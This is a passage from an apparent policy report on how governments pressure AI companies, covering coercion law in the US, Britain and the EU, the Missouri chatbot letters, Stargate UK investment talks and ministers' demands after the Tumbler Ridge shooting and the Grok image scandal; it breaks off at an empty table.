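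Tone is often the easiest factor to prove, because there is a letter or email to read. Judges look at whether the official asked or ordered, and how often the official followed up. Polite wording isn't a complete defence. The appeals court in *Vullo* found the letters to insurers even-handed, but the Supreme Court criticised it for considering them separately from the private meeting with Lloyd's. A company that keeps the letter but takes no notes of the meeting may therefore lack the more important evidence.

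Whether an official has authority can mostly be determined by reading statutes. Sotomayor's example was that a local group would take a stern letter more seriously from a federal prosecutor than from a school board in another state. But the official doesn't need direct power over the recipient. Rhode Island's commission could only refer cases to others. In *Backpage v. Dart* (2015), an appeals court found that an Illinois sheriff had coerced Visa and Mastercard into cutting off a classified advertising site, although he didn't regulate either company. When an official calls an AI developer, the relevant authority may belong to a colleague of that official, such as the minister who approves contracts.

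Evidence of how a company understood a message usually comes from its own files. Silverstein testified that he had acted to avoid "some sort of a court action". According to *Unanimous First Amendment Victory for the NRA (Represented by the ACLU)*, a Volokh Conspiracy post by one of the NRA's lawyers, minutes of a Lloyd's board meeting recorded that the state's investigation had turned the gun issue into a regulatory and legal matter. Notes from the time are better evidence than later statements, since a company may afterwards want to look like a victim or stay on good terms with the government. The legal question is still how a reasonable recipient would have understood the message, so a company can have a good claim even though it refused, or a bad one because the letter that panicked it was mild.

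The appeals court in *Vullo* described the mention of consequences as perhaps the most important factor. An official rarely writes "do this or I will prosecute", so lawyers look for a penalty and a request in the same conversation, or for a penalty that arrives soon after a refusal. The Lloyd's meeting was so damaging for Vullo because the alleged offer covered violations unrelated to the NRA. A regulator settling a case about one product normally has no reason to discuss a customer's politics.

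### Criticism, threats and punishment

The First Amendment doesn't require officials to be neutral when they speak for the government. They may call a company reckless or urge customers to leave it. Voters are supposed to hold them accountable for such speech, but Sotomayor noted that this check is especially poor when an official makes a threat in a private meeting. The British AI minister's complaint about "tech bros and oligarchs" would probably count as government speech under the American rule, because he made it in public and didn't threaten to penalize any company for refusing to comply.

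An official coerces a company by threatening consequences if it doesn't comply, and retaliates by punishing someone for speech that has already happened. An investigation can itself be the punishment. In *Media Matters v. Paxton* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld an order against the Texas attorney general's demand for documents from a media watchdog, finding that the demand was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. A court also ruled for Anthropic on a retaliation claim in its dispute with the Pentagon.

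Retaliation cases also require different evidence. The plaintiff usually has to show that its speech was a motivating reason for the government's action, but the government can still win by showing that it would have acted the same way regardless of the speech. The Federal Trade Commission would probably rely on that defence if Anthropic claimed that the agency's investigation was retaliation for the company's views on AI policy.

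Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson warned in *Vullo* against treating coercion as unlawful in itself. Governments enforce laws by threatening penalties, and a regulator who tells a company to fix a dangerous product or face a fine is doing her job. A First Amendment plaintiff also has to explain how the coercion harmed someone's speech.

### Pressure these cases don't cover

That requirement excludes most pressure over investment. If an official threatens to hold up a company's grid connection unless it builds a second data centre, that is coercion in any ordinary sense, but building a data centre isn't speech. The company would have to argue that the official misused their power over the connection, under whatever law grants that power.

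Releases and safeguards are harder to classify. FIRE's *Why we shouldn't let the government hit mute on AI speech* argues that developers express themselves through chatbots much as writers do through books. Courts haven't settled the point. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined in May 2025 to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output was speech. Even if it is speech, an official who wants a model kept back until it passes hacking tests is worried about what the software can do rather than the views it expresses. The US government's pressure on OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 falls into this uncertain area.

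A bigger gap is that companies that comply quietly rarely sue. In *Bantam Books* the justices recognised that a distributor who loses a few titles has little reason to sue, so they let the publishers sue instead. An AI company that delays a launch by two weeks also has little reason to sue, since giving in does it little harm and the official will still hold the same powers next month. Its users could try, but after *Murthy* they would need evidence held by the company. The small number of lawsuits is therefore poor evidence that officials rarely apply improper pressure.

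There is still a good argument for keeping the doctrine narrow, because companies need officials to tell them about attacks and dangerous flaws, sometimes bluntly. Techdirt, which strongly opposed the *Murthy* lawsuit, said the first injunction in the case halted nearly all communication between the government and websites. An agency under an order like that might hesitate to warn an AI developer that someone was stealing its model. A rule about how officials use their powers, like those in Britain and the EU, is the better remedy for pressure over investment or safeguards.

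### Britain and the EU: the purpose of a power

*Padfield*, the 1968 British case on using a power for its proper purpose, also shows how judges test an official's reasons. The minister refused to send milk producers' complaint about prices to a committee, partly because he would be expected to act if the committee upheld it. The judges held that avoiding political embarrassment was not a good reason to refuse. A minister must consider the factors the statute makes relevant and ignore others.

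*Wheeler v Leicester City Council* (1985) comes closest to the American cases. The council asked a rugby club to condemn a tour of apartheid South Africa that some of its players had joined. The club opposed apartheid but wouldn't tell its players what to do, so the council barred it from a public ground for a year. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled for the club. Lord Roskill accepted that the council could try to persuade the club, even forcefully, but said it could not back its views with sanctions when the club had done nothing wrong.

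British law also protects a company's lawful business decisions, which the First Amendment cases mostly don't. In *R v Lewisham Council, ex parte Shell* (1988), a council had boycotted Shell's products, partly to pressure the Shell group to leave South Africa. The court held the boycott unlawful because the council had used its purchasing power to punish Shell for trading there, which was legal. An AI company could make a similar argument if a public body cancelled an unrelated contract because the company wouldn't bring forward a launch.

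Regulators get some protection as well. When Parliament gives someone a decision, that person must make it personally, not on someone else's instructions. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), a court overturned a planning decision because the housing minister had in effect let the agriculture minister make it. If a minister told Ofcom to open a case against one chatbot company, the company could use that instruction to challenge the case. The minister can still influence Ofcom lawfully. Under the Online Safety Act, for example, the minister can order it to revise a draft code of practice on listed grounds such as public safety.

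The Ministerial Code, which sets standards of conduct for British ministers, covers some contact that never leads to a formal decision. Ministers must avoid conflicts between their public duties and private interests. An official should be present when they discuss government business, and a minister who discusses it alone with a company, perhaps at a dinner, should report anything significant to the department. The department's note may be the only record of the conversation. The prime minister decides the consequences of a breach, but a breach doesn't by itself make a decision unlawful.

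To show misuse of powers in the EU's courts, a company needs objective, relevant and consistent evidence that a decision's main purpose was different from the stated one. Few companies manage to prove this. They have a better chance of showing that the Commission breached its duties under EU law to give adequate reasons and to hear them before deciding. The courts have been stricter about the independence of regulators. In *Commission v Germany* (2010), the Court of Justice held that state supervision of data protection authorities was unlawful even without proof of interference. The risk of political influence was enough, because an authority might comply in advance with the state's wishes.

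British and EU courts, like American ones, mainly review decisions, so a phone call that produces no decision gives judges little to cancel. Companies also have little time to bring a challenge, usually three months at most in Britain and about two in the EU, so one that waits to see whether relations improve may miss the deadline.

### The Missouri letters

On 9 July 2025, the office of Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about their chatbots. A nonprofit had asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. In its letter to Microsoft, the Missouri Attorney General's Office (2025) wrote that three of the six had ranked Donald Trump last and one had refused to answer. The office asked for an explanation and for internal documents on how the chatbot came to rank Trump unfavourably, and expected a reply within 30 days.

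The Missouri Attorney General's Office asked for "voluntary compliance" and a reply at Microsoft's "earliest convenience", but it also called the results openly biased and accused the industry of a long record of failures. Its press release, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, described the request as a "formal demand letter", and Bailey promised to push back against "censorship targeted at our President". A court following *Vullo* would read the letter and the press release together and give the word "voluntary" less weight.

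Bailey's authority was strong and direct. Missouri's consumer protection law lets the attorney general investigate deceptive business practices and take companies to court, and he wrote in his letter that Microsoft's activities fell "squarely within my authority".

There is much less evidence of how the companies took it. FIRE wrote that the letter "no doubt" put considerable pressure on OpenAI, but that is an inference by a group that campaigns on the issue. FIRE also noted that no lawsuit followed. Outsiders read the letters as a warning. The law firm Kelley Drye's article *State AGs, and Mark Twain, Hold Companies Accountable for AI Use* picked out the hint that a company might lose its immunity under Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for other people's posts. This helps to show what a reasonable recipient might have thought, but board minutes or internal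 emails would be much better evidence of how the companies took the letters.

The consequences were fairly explicit. The letter raised the consumer law and the possible loss of immunity, and Bailey tied both to the companies' answers about one politician. He added in the press release that deceptive chatbots "may very well violate Missouri law".

Missouri's best defence is that it was investigating false advertising. If a company sells its chatbot as neutral while secretly training it to favour one party, consumers have a real complaint, and two of the letter's four requests fit that theory. But the letter quotes no Microsoft advertisement, and a ranking of presidents is an opinion, which no regulator can show to be objectively false. The factual basis was also weak. The letter counted Microsoft's Copilot among the three chatbots that put Trump last, while the press release named ChatGPT,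 Meta AI and Gemini, so if only three did, one of the documents is wrong.

Three of the four factors point to coercion, and the demand for records about Trump's ranking suggests that Bailey objected to a viewpoint. If chatbot answers count as speech, a company could probably have survived a motion to dismiss, which is all the NRA had to do. Winning a court order or damages would have been harder without evidence that the letters had changed an answer or caused some other injury. *Murthy* would have been less of an obstacle than it was for social media users, because the company would have been suing over pressure on itself.

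The same office had led the *Murthy* lawsuit. The inconsistency does not affect the legal test, but the companies were facing opposite complaints at the time. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* observed that Congressman Jim Jordan was pursuing many of the same firms for allegedly censoring too much, while Missouri in effect wanted them to censor their chatbots more.

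### What would change the result

If Bailey had only given a speech calling the rankings absurd, he would have been well within his rights. The same would probably be true of a letter from a single legislator with no power to investigate. In *Kennedy v. Warren* (2023), an appeals court treated Senator Elizabeth Warren's letter to Amazon about a book on COVID as persuasion, partly because she had no such power on her own.

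A better investigation would have started with an advertisement that promised political neutrality. Missouri would have asked every company making that promise, including any whose chatbot had ranked Trump first, for evidence to support it, without mentioning a preferred answer. The companies might have felt just as much pressure, but Missouri would have had an ordinary reason for applying it.

The case against Missouri would have been much stronger if Bailey had offered to drop an unrelated privacy investigation in return for a different ranking, which is close to what Vullo allegedly offered Lloyd's. An email from an executive telling engineers to change the answer because of the letter would have supplied the missing proof of causation. But if the engineers had already scheduled the change, the company would have had the same difficulty proving causation as Hines did.

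The result changes when officials threaten a company over a security failure instead of a political opinion, even if the threats are worse. In August 2026, State attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach. They accused it of "alarming misconduct", cited possible violations of state and federal law, and told it to preserve documents. The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), which led the group, listed Missouri among the states that joined. It reported that the group also wanted OpenAI to stop the tests that had led to the hacking until it could run them safely. In tone, authority and consequences, this letter is at least as coercive as Bailey's. But the officials were trying to stop a company from damaging other people's computers, so a First Amendment claim would be weak.

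### Questions to ask in any country

A company can use these questions when a request arrives, and an official can use them before sending one.

1. What is the public ground? The official should be able to name a harm or a public benefit that would still matter if the company were a political ally.
2. Which power applies? If the official has none, the request should make clear that the company may refuse.
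3. What will happen if the company refuses? Look for offers as well as threats, and for remarks in meetings that don't appear in the letter.
4. How does that consequence relate to the request? A fine for ignoring a safety rule follows from the rule, but a delayed planning decision has nothing to do with when a model is ready.
5. Are rivals getting the same treatment? If not, the official should be able to point to a difference in their conduct or in the risk.
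6. Who can review it? The company should know which court, regulator or senior official could overturn the decision, and how long it has to ask.

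## Pressing a company over investment

Disputes about AI investment rarely reach court, partly because a company that dislikes the terms can usually build elsewhere. Ministers and companies bargain instead, and most of this bargaining is legitimate. It can become a safety problem when the same people are also discussing how the government will test the company's models or how strict the next AI law should be.

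### What each side can trade

Data centre developers mostly want electricity, soon and at a good price. Britain offers this through AI Growth Zones, areas where the government speeds up planning and grid connections. According to the law firm CMS, the government expects its measures to cut the wait for power by up to five years and save a 500-megawatt data centre up to £80 million a year in electricity bills. If the data centre ran at full power all year, the saving would be about £18 per megawatt-hour, which is useful because Britain has some of the highest industrial power prices in the developed world. Local councils can keep all the growth in business rates from a zone for 25 years, which gives them a reason to approve projects.

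Ministers can also offer public contracts and more favourable regulation. For AI developers, the relevant regulation is often copyright law, particularly whether they may train models on books and music without permission.

The companies offer jobs, tax revenue and computing capacity in Britain. Governments want local capacity, or "sovereign compute", partly because banks, hospitals and security agencies may need their data to stay under national law. Ministers also get publicity from announcing an investment by a famous company.

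In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described an "obsolescing bargain", in which a foreign investor has more bargaining power until it builds, and the host government has more afterwards, because the investor can't move a mine. A public announcement adds to the investor's early advantage, because the minister takes the credit that day but the company doesn't spend much until construction starts. Until then, the company can withdraw at little cost and embarrass the government.

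### What OpenAI promised in September 2025

OpenAI announced Stargate UK on 16 September 2025, to coincide with President Trump's state visit. Its partners were the chipmaker Nvidia and Nscale, a young British company that builds data centres. According to *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025), OpenAI would "explore" taking up to 8,000 AI chips in the first quarter of 2026, and might eventually take 31,000. OpenAI expected to use several sites but named only one, Cobalt Park in North Tyneside, which would be part of a new AI Growth Zone.

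Ministers made it sound firmer. In the UK government's *US-UK pact will boost advances in drug discovery*, a press release from the same day, they listed OpenAI among the companies that would "commit a combined £31 billion" to British AI and technology. But the pledges in that release add up to about £31 billion without OpenAI:

| Company | Pledge |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | £22 billion |
| Google | £5 billion |
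| CoreWeave | £1.5 billion |
| Salesforce | £1.4 billion |
| AI Pathfinder | Over £1 billion |
| BlackRock | £500 million |
| Scale AI | £39 million |

The government gave no figure for OpenAI, so Stargate UK helped promote the package without visibly adding to its total. The money pledged also covered more than new buildings. Microsoft's pledge included the running costs of its British operations, and Google's included research.

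The chip numbers were similarly loose. Nscale (2025) announced an "overall commitment" of up to 58,640 Nvidia chips. Microsoft's planned supercomputer in Loughton, Essex, accounted for just over 23,000, so Nscale was probably counting most or all of the 31,000 that OpenAI might later want.

The UK government's *North East England set for billions in investment and thousands of jobs* put potential private investment in the new zone at up to £30 billion. CIBSE Journal's *Billions pledged for nuclear and AI in landmark US tech deal* described £20 billion of this as money that zone status "could attract" to a site in Blyth. The North East Combined Authority's *AI Growth Zone prospectus* counts only £10 billion as committed.

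### Why OpenAI paused

On 9 April 2026, OpenAI paused the project. It said it would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). OpenAI had planned to explore taking the first 8,000 chips in the first quarter of 2026, which had ended nine days earlier. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* found no planning applications for data centre capacity at Cobalt Park, and no construction.

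The complaint about regulation seems to have been mainly about copyright. The government first planned to let developers train on copyrighted work, but retreated after a campaign by musicians including Elton John and Dua Lipa. In late March it kept the restrictions in place for the time being. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, told Computer Weekly that it was "laughable" to blame regulation when the rest of Europe had similar copyright problems. He thought energy costs and overstretched investment plans were more likely reasons.

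Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was limiting its spending ahead of a stock market listing. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy chief information officer for the UK government, agreed that the listing mattered and also cited scarce chips, doubts about how soon AI would pay off, and reports of delays at similar American projects. He suggested that OpenAI might be using the pause to press ministers for clearer support.

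Energy is the better supported of OpenAI's two stated reasons. OpenAI kept expanding in London, where it mainly needs researchers and offices. Constantin reported in *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing to expand there, in a market with record demand for office space. So OpenAI was still willing to invest in Britain but held back on data centres, which use a lot of power. The planned listing could also explain this, since data centres cost far more than offices, and OpenAI has published nothing that shows how much weight it gave each reason.

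### How ministers and the opposition responded

An MP asked what the government would do to prevent further withdrawals of AI investment. Narayan, the AI minister, replied on 28 April that "decisions on investment are a matter for private companies", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Growth Zones* (2026). He added that the government was creating the right conditions for investment and still working with OpenAI. He also said that most of the large projects had press releases on the government's website.

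Narayan was right that he couldn't order OpenAI to build, but seven months earlier the government had presented the same private decision as a result of its diplomacy. The press releases he referred to also don't help much, because they don't show what either side had agreed to do.

Opposition parties blamed the government. In Computing's *UK AI ambitions hit as OpenAI pauses major Stargate investment*, the Liberal Democrat spokesperson Victoria Collins called the pause a "wake-up call" on energy prices and infrastructure. The Conservative Ben Spencer accepted OpenAI's stated reasons as evidence that Britain was becoming less competitive. Clive Lewis, a Labour MP, accused his own party's government of putting announcements ahead of delivery.

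The government's spokesperson replied that the AI sector had attracted more than £100 billion of private investment since Labour took office. The technology department used the same figure to reject claims of "phantom investments", according to the trade publication Capacity. Peter Kyle, the business secretary, said the technology partnership with America "has unleashed, or is unleashing" $300 billion of commercial activity, according to City AM's *Peter Kyle touts US opportunities as OpenAI pauses UK investment*. These totals don't resolve Lewis's point because they don't separate finished projects from promised ones.

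### What has happened since

In July, the Guardian reported that OpenAI had apparently never visited a key Stargate UK site before announcing the project (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*). An earlier investigation had found a scaffolding yard and no sign of construction on the site of the planned supercomputer.

Nscale did better abroad. In August, Anthropic agreed to spend $45 billion over six years on computing capacity at Nscale's campus in West Virginia (Stanciuc, *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale*, 2026). Demand for Nscale's services was clearly strong, so a general shortage of customers doesn't explain the trouble in Britain well.

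In October, Microsoft pulled out of the Loughton project, where it had agreed to lease capacity from Nscale, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026). Ingham reported in *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (2026) that the site would not get grid power until the 2030s and that Nscale said it was still committed to building there. Loughton was a more serious loss than Stargate UK because Microsoft had gone beyond "exploring" and agreed to a lease. Even with an excellent relationship with Microsoft, ministers could not have offered it electricity in time.

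### Who was pressing whom

In public, at least, OpenAI put more pressure on the government than it received. It named two changes it wanted and held back the project until it got them. Calling this a threat would go too far, since a company may decline to build at a loss and say why, and nobody has published evidence that OpenAI paused to change policy.

Ministers had little leverage over OpenAI. It had not started building at Cobalt Park, so they could not delay construction or threaten a working site.

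The pause had nothing to do with what a model might do, so it wasn't a safety decision. The test of independence would matter only if OpenAI had offered to restart the project in return for weaker safety rules, or if ministers had asked it to release a model sooner in return for cheaper power. There is no public evidence of either. But "regulation" is a vague word, and a company that doesn't define it leaves ministers to guess which rules it wants relaxed.

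### Harder bargains in Washington

The US government has bargained with chip companies from a much stronger position. On 7 August 2025, President Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his ties to Chinese companies. Tan met Trump a few days later and kept his job. On 22 August, Intel agreed to give the government about 10% of its shares for $8.9 billion. Most of that was grant money the government had already awarded Intel but not yet paid, and the rest came from a programme to make secure chips.

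The government took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Even so, a company that depends on grants can't easily refuse to give the government a stake when the president has just called for its chief executive to resign. If Tan's ties were a real security problem, taking a stake in Intel did not fix it.

Nvidia's case is closer to a safety decision. In April 2025, the Commerce Department required a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, on national security grounds. In August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licences. Trump said he had first asked for 20%. In December he agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 in China for a 25% share.

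Officials argued that the H20 was an old chip and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. This security argument may be right, but it doesn't depend on Nvidia paying anything. The payment gives the government a financial reason to find that a sale is safe. It is also legally doubtful, because the Export Control Reform Act bars fees for licence applications and the US Constitution bars taxes on exports.

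A government that owned shares in an AI developer would have the same conflict of interest. It would profit from a successful launch while its own testers were deciding whether the model was dangerous. Giving up a board seat wouldn't solve this, since the government could still use its other powers to protect the value of its shares.

### Courting a company in dispute with another government

In spring 2026, Britain tried to benefit from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its AI. Reuters' *Britain woos Anthropic expansion after US defence clash, FT says* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report that British officials wanted to persuade the company to expand in Britain, with proposals ranging from a larger London office to a dual stock listing. According to City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash*, staff at the technology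 department drew up the plans with support from the prime minister's office and meant to present them to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, when he visited in late May. Both accounts rest on the Financial Times's unnamed sources, and neither Anthropic nor the department immediately commented to Reuters.

An offer like this can help a company keep its safeguards, because a threat from one government matters less if another will welcome the company. But the host may also be tempted to be lenient with a company it has worked hard to attract. Anthropic's London expansion doesn't show that the offer worked, since OpenAI, which had no such dispute, was expanding there too.

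Britain's offer couldn't protect Anthropic from American law. When Washington imposed export controls on the company's best models in June, White House officials signalled that there was "zero chance" of an exemption for Britain, as Koopman reported in *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (2026).

### How investment talks can reach safety

The best documented link is the memorandum of understanding, a written statement of two parties' shared intentions. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) has one section on infrastructure, including a possible role for OpenAI in AI Growth Zones, and the next on sharing technical information about risks and expanding OpenAI's work with the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) combines public services,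 security research and the supply chain for future infrastructure. Both memoranda are voluntary and have no legal force.

Other governments also combine the subjects. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* that Anthropic opened an office in Singapore and signed an agreement with its government on safety and model evaluation, but gave no investment figure or headcount. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* and the UK government includes exports of chips and data centres alongside cooperation between the two countries' testing bodies in a single list.

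There are good reasons to discuss these things together. Testers need computing power, data centres need protection from spies, and a chief executive may give more time to a government that is also a host and a customer. But the British technology department runs the AI Security Institute, seeks investment from the companies the institute tests, and buys from them. It later chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for the GOV.UK website, and the company described this work as building on the memorandum. An official who wants to please Anthropic for the sake of an investment or a contract could pressure the testers, and Anthropic could make testing harder if a contract went badly. No published evidence shows that either has happened.

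The timing of the Anthropic memorandum made people suspicious. Ministers announced it in February 2025 alongside a plan that renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, as ITPro's *UK government signs up Anthropic to improve public services* noted. Fortune covered both in one headline, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (2025). They were part of the same plan, but that doesn't show that Anthropic asked for the change or that ministers made it to win the deal.

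*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute in September 2026. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Narayan said in October that the institute would keep its early access to frontier models after a White House hold. This suggests that the gap in testing originated in Washington, though someone who knew only about the investment talks might suspect a dispute over their terms.

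Britain's delayed AI bill is a more plausible case of economic interests affecting safety. Labour came to power in 2024 promising binding rules for the most powerful models. In February 2025, the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in step with the Trump administration. After the Stargate pause, the Conservative peer Chris Holmes complained to Computer Weekly that the government still seemed to have no plans to include a bill in the King's Speech in May, which sets out its programme of new laws. The Guardian's sources gave a political reason for the delay, but nobody has shown that a particular company secured the delay in exchange for an investment.

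Ministers have openly pressed a regulator to favour growth, though not over AI safety. In January 2025, they pushed out the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, Marcus Bokkerink, because they thought he wasn't focused enough on growth. His interim replacement, Doug Gurr, had run Amazon's British business. Six weeks later the authority decided that it had no power under merger law to investigate Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. There's no public evidence that ministers influenced that decision, but Bokkerink's removal showed other regulators that they could lose their jobs if they put investors off.

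### Practical choices for both sides

Governments should negotiate investment and safety testing separately, with different officials and different documents. Investment officials shouldn't see test results before ministers do, or have any say in what the testers publish. A company can do the same by keeping the people who negotiate sites and power prices off its safety panel. Separation takes away some of ministers' leverage, and some problems need both teams. One minister may also still oversee both. A fixed timetable for publishing test results would help, because a minister who wanted to time the results to help a negotiation would have to break it openly.

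An agreement that has to cover both safety research and investment should rule out favours. The memorandum that the Australian Government (2026) signed with Anthropic covers safety research and data centres, but states that it gives no preferential treatment in procurement, grants or regulatory decisions. The British memoranda mention only procurement, not regulation. A disclaimer won't stop a determined minister, but officials can cite it when a company asks for a favour.

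Both sides should also publish what the company will build and by when, what the public will provide, and what lets either side withdraw. Registers of ministerial meetings can show that they talked, but not what they offered each other. Companies will object that power prices and chip orders are commercially sensitive. The government could withhold those figures for a limited time and still publish the conditions. If it had published the conditions for Stargate UK, people would have known in September 2025 whether OpenAI's involvement depended on copyright law.

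Finally, ministers shouldn't announce something as a commitment unless someone has contracted to do it. They can still publicise early talks, which may attract other investors, but they should give separate totals for signed contracts, company plans and hopes. OpenAI's "explore" belonged with the hopes. A minister who has described it that way has much less to lose if the company withdraws, and less reason to offer it concessions on safety to keep it.

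## Demanding changes after a product causes harm

A minister who wants an AI company to build a data centre has to offer it something in return. After the company's product has hurt people, the minister can demand changes without offering anything, because the public is angry and the company wants the news coverage to end.

These disputes tend to follow the same order. A newspaper or a victim reveals that a product contributed to a harm. A minister makes a public statement, then summons the company or sends it a letter with a deadline. The company replies with a list of changes, some of which it may already have made. After that, the government proposes a rule, a regulator investigates, or attention moves on. The early steps take days and the last can take a year, so ministers make most of their demands before anyone has established the facts.

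### Tumbler Ridge and the account OpenAI didn't report

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia (BC), and then herself. Six of the victims died at the local secondary school. Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. An automated system had detected Van Rootselaar's account and passed it to human reviewers. OpenAI banned the account for breaking its usage policy, but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that its rules then required before telling the police. It contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the shooting, and then discovered that Van Rootselaar had used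 a second account.

Solomon issued his first statement on Saturday 21 February, and his staff met OpenAI officials the next day, according to the Star Tribune. On Monday he called the company's silence "very disturbing" and said he had summoned its senior safety team to Ottawa, GMA Network reported. Canadian ministers can't compel a company to attend a meeting, so OpenAI could legally have refused, though refusing would have been difficult.

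OpenAI's safety team met Solomon and the ministers for justice, public safety and culture on Tuesday evening. Solomon complained afterwards that the company had brought no concrete proposals. Taylor (2026), in *AI minister 'disappointed' by OpenAI's response to enhancing safety after Tumbler Ridge*, quotes the justice minister, Sean Fraser, warning that if changes were not "forthcoming very quickly, the government's going to be making changes".

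Fraser was threatening new legislation, which is one of the most legitimate threats a minister can make, because a law would normally bind OpenAI's competitors too and Parliament would have to vote for it. But "very quickly" is not a specific deadline, and neither minister said publicly which changes would be enough.

O'Leary replied on 26 February, committing OpenAI to keep strengthening its rules for referring users to the police, set up a direct contact with Canadian law enforcement, point distressed users to local support, and get better at catching banned users who return. She also disclosed that the company had loosened its referral criteria several months earlier. Under the new criteria, a user no longer had to reveal the target, means and timing of an attack, and OpenAI would have reported Van Rootselaar's account.

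The most important change came before the ministers got involved. The direct police contact is the only commitment O'Leary attributed specifically to their request.

The next day, Solomon objected that the letter contained no detailed plan, according to Global News' *AI minister wants more clarity on OpenAI’s changes after Tumbler Ridge*. On 4 March he held a video call with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In a statement quoted in Ernst's *OpenAI makes changes to safeguard Canadians, says Solomon*, Solomon listed "several actions, which Mr. Altman has agreed to do". BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* pointed out that several of these closely matched the letter.

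Solomon's main addition was a request that OpenAI apply its new criteria to everything it had flagged in the past year and send the RCMP anything it had missed. He said Altman had confirmed that this was already under way. Osman (2026) reports in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that OpenAI wouldn't comment on the request.

| Demand | Power behind it | Deadline | What OpenAI did | What happened later |
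|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain why it didn't alert police | None | Meeting on 24 February | Sent its safety team | BC said in September that OpenAI had refused to hand over the chats |
| Propose concrete safety changes | Threat of legislation | "Very quickly" | Made four commitments within two days | Solomon found no detailed plan in them |
| Recheck a year of flagged cases | Request to Altman | None announced | Had already begun, according to Solomon | OpenAI wouldn't confirm it to reporters |
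| Let Canada's AI Safety Institute examine its protocols | Request to Altman | None announced | Entered talks about access | The two sides were still settling terms on 30 April |
| Give BC's privacy commissioner documents on its policies and the shooter's chats | BC privacy law | Order in September, after a request in February | Did not comply with the request | OpenAI challenged the order in court |

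Solomon had trouble checking the promises. On 10 April he said the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government research body, had gained access to all of OpenAI's protocols (Karadeglija 2026, *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*). Less than three weeks later he said the institute was still working out "exactly what they're going to get" (Narcity, *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge*). The institute had no power to compel OpenAI, so the company could negotiate over what to show it.

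Legislation followed on 10 June, when the Government of Canada (2026) introduced Bill C-34, an online safety bill that covers chatbots as well as social media. The bill would require AI companies to act responsibly and to have protocols for intervening in a crisis, according to paNOW's *Ottawa moves to bar kids under 16 from social media, regulate chatbots* (2026). It would also let a new regulator impose very large fines, according to Osman and Patriquin's *Online harms bill would give new regulator power to slap massive fines* (2026).

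British Columbia sued OpenAI in California on 21 September. Its central allegation is that OpenAI's leaders overruled reviewers who recommended telling the RCMP (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). No court has tested this. If it is true, the ministers were asking about the wrong thing in February, since a looser threshold does little good if executives can ignore the people who apply it. Four days after the province sued, its attorney general was also asking Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

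### The Grok images

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. In late December 2025, X users found that they could reply to a photo of a woman and have Grok edit it to undress her, usually down to a bikini or less. Grok posted the results publicly, and some of them showed children. Unlike the shooting, this harm was visible to anyone and still happening while governments decided what to do.

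India acted first, on 2 January 2026, when its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology gave X 72 hours to remove unlawful images, review how Grok worked and report back. The ministry warned that X could lose its "safe harbour", which protects platforms from liability for what users post. It later extended the deadline to 7 January.

Malaysia's communications regulator sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January. It judged that the companies' replies relied too heavily on users to report images after the fact, and it blocked Grok on 11 January. Indonesia's communications ministry had blocked Grok the day before and called in X to explain itself.

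In Britain, Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting users. X met the deadline, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. On 8 January, the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year, then opened its own investigation on 26 January.

X changed the product twice. On 9 January it limited Grok's image tool on X to paying subscribers, and the British prime minister's spokesperson complained that this turned the making of unlawful images into a premium service. On 14 January X announced that it had stopped all users, including paying subscribers, from using the Grok account to edit photos of real people into revealing clothing. It also promised to block such images in Grok wherever they were illegal.

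| Government | Demand | Power | Deadline | Response | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
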